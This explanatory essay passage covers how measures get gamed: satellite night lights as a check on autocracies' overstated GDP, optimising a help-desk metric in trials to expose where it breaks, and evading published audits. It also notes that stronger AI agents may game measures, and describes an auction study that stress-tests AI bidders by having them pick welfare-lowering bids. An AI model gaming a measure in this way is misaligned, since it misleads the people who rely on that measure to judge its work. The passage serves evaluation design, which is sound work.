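In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) asked whether the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the same title. In an early version, reported by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), 10 per cent more light went with 2.4 per cent more GDP in the freest countries and 2.9 to 3.4 per cent more in the least free. In the published version, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their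 annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent becomes a reported 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years at those rates, an economy that grew by 52 per cent would be reported as having grown by 75 per cent.

The estimate depends on the assumption that light and GDP would otherwise have the same relationship under both kinds of government. An autocracy might grow by building factories that emit little light. A draft from April 2018, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, put the exaggeration in the most autocratic countries at 15 to 30 per cent and found that differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity did not explain it. The gap was wider in years of low growth, before elections, and once a country had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. Governments have more reason to exaggerate at those times, whereas the effect of a different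 industrial structure would not obviously change before elections.

The satellite data are independent, but they have flaws. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2019), in *Which Night Lights Data Should we Use in Economics, and Where?*, criticise the older satellite series, which the study used, for blurred images, a ceiling on the brightness it can record and a lack of calibration. They found it a poor guide to GDP outside cities in Indonesia. *Illuminating the Global South* describes conflicting results: lights track regional economies well in India but not in the rural areas of several other countries. Such errors would make the comparison between autocracies and democracies less precise if they were random, and would bias it if they differed with the type of government, for example because more people in autocracies live where the satellite performs badly.

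The draft puts China among the countries whose reported growth most exceeds what their lights suggest. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) instead used lights to decide how much weight to give various Chinese economic statistics, and concluded that growth may have been higher than officials reported. The two studies could both be right, because the 2018 paper focuses on the period around 2015, after the draft's data end. Its method depends on the assumption that errors in the lights are independent of errors in the other figures, as the New York Fed explains.

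Democracies may also exaggerate their growth, so using them as a baseline may understate how much autocracies exaggerate. The economist Ho Fai Chan and coauthors found that democratic governments gain support after overstating growth. If democracies overstate growth by 5 per cent and autocracies by a further 35 per cent on top of that, autocracies overstate it by about 42 per cent (1.05 × 1.35 ≈ 1.42).

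Even perfect satellite data on lights would only confirm how much activity took place. The data can show that a reported factory doesn't exist, but a real factory gives off the same light whether or not its smoke ruins the neighbours' laundry.

### Optimise hard in a trial

A measure that tracks welfare under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once people aim at it, so the evaluator should aim at it before anyone else does. She asks people or programs to raise the total as far as they can, then measures the target carefully for the winners. Suppose a company wants to score its help desk by the number of cases closed. It simulates 1,000 sets of working rules, puts the highest-scoring ones into practice on a small scale, and calls the customers a month later to ask whether their problem is solved. It might find:

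| Working rules | Cases closed | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 100 | 60 |
| Best of 10 | 130 | 75 |
| Best of 100 | 160 | 70 |
| Best of 1,000 | 190 | 35 |

If the company had tested only the best of ten sets of rules, it would have adopted the measure with confidence. The later rows show that the measure becomes misleading somewhere between ten and a hundred sets. The company can also use these rows to find out how the last set closes so many cases without solving them, and then stop counting those cases.

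The evaluator should judge the winners on new data. In the hotel simulation, the four guests who seemed to gain most gained far less when Zhu and Chang reran their cases. She should also check a few ordinary entries the same way, to see whether any fault she finds is specific to the winners or affects ordinary entries too.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* compared a policy built to maximise revenue in the first one to six months with one built to maximise the surrogate index. The index policy detectably outperformed the company's existing practice on long-term revenue, but the short-term policy did not. Short-term revenue is part of long-term revenue, so the two are bound to be correlated, yet targeting early revenue brought no clear benefit. Sigerson and colleagues add that the study had little statistical power to compare the index policy with one based on the true long-term outcome,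 so the similar results don't show that the two policies are equally good.

An evaluator can also search for bad outcomes directly. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines auctions in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, and solves each market twice. In the ordinary version, bidders adjust their bids in their own interest until the bids settle. In the adversarial version, each bidder picks the bid that lowers total welfare the most while still earning it at least 95 per cent of the highest surplus it could get. If one bid earned a model 100 and left total welfare at 150, while another earned it 96 and left total welfare at 60, the model would choose the first in the ordinary version and the second in the adversarial one. The study reports total welfare in both versions as a share of the first best. A large gap between them would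 mean that welfare depends on choices that make little difference to the bidders themselves.

Trials of this kind reveal only the loopholes that participants find. Staff competing for a small prize over a month may miss some that they would find over five years with their salaries at stake, and better AI agents may game a measure that today's agents can't. Some trials would also be wrong to run on real people, such as rewarding surgeons for a low average death rate to see which patients they turn away.

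### The view of the target that every check needs

Zhu and Chang point out that an evaluator can't recover a difference that her records leave out. Suppose two hotel conversations end with the same offer, price and profit, but in one the hotel used the guest's private budget to set the price. An evaluator who kept only the final figures can't tell the two apart by any calculation, so she needs the transcripts. The same holds for welfare. If two people spend the same hours on an app and give it the same rating, but one later regrets it, no formula that uses only hours and ratings can separate them. Somebody has to decide what would count as having done them good, and then ask them, watch what happens to them, or wait.

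People who know how a check works can avoid it. In the satellite study, the exaggeration was concentrated in public investment and government spending. Martinez explains in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that autocratic governments left alone the figures others could verify, such as trade, which the partner country also records. Similarly, an auditor who announces that she will investigate any token that returns to its first account within a day can expect wash traders to wait two days.

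A published check is harder to evade if cases are drawn at random after the fact, because the people responsible can't know in advance which interactions to tidy up. If 5 per cent of 10,000 interactions are worthless and an inspector picks 50 at random, she has a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one worthless one. But she will catch it only if she can recognise a worthless interaction.
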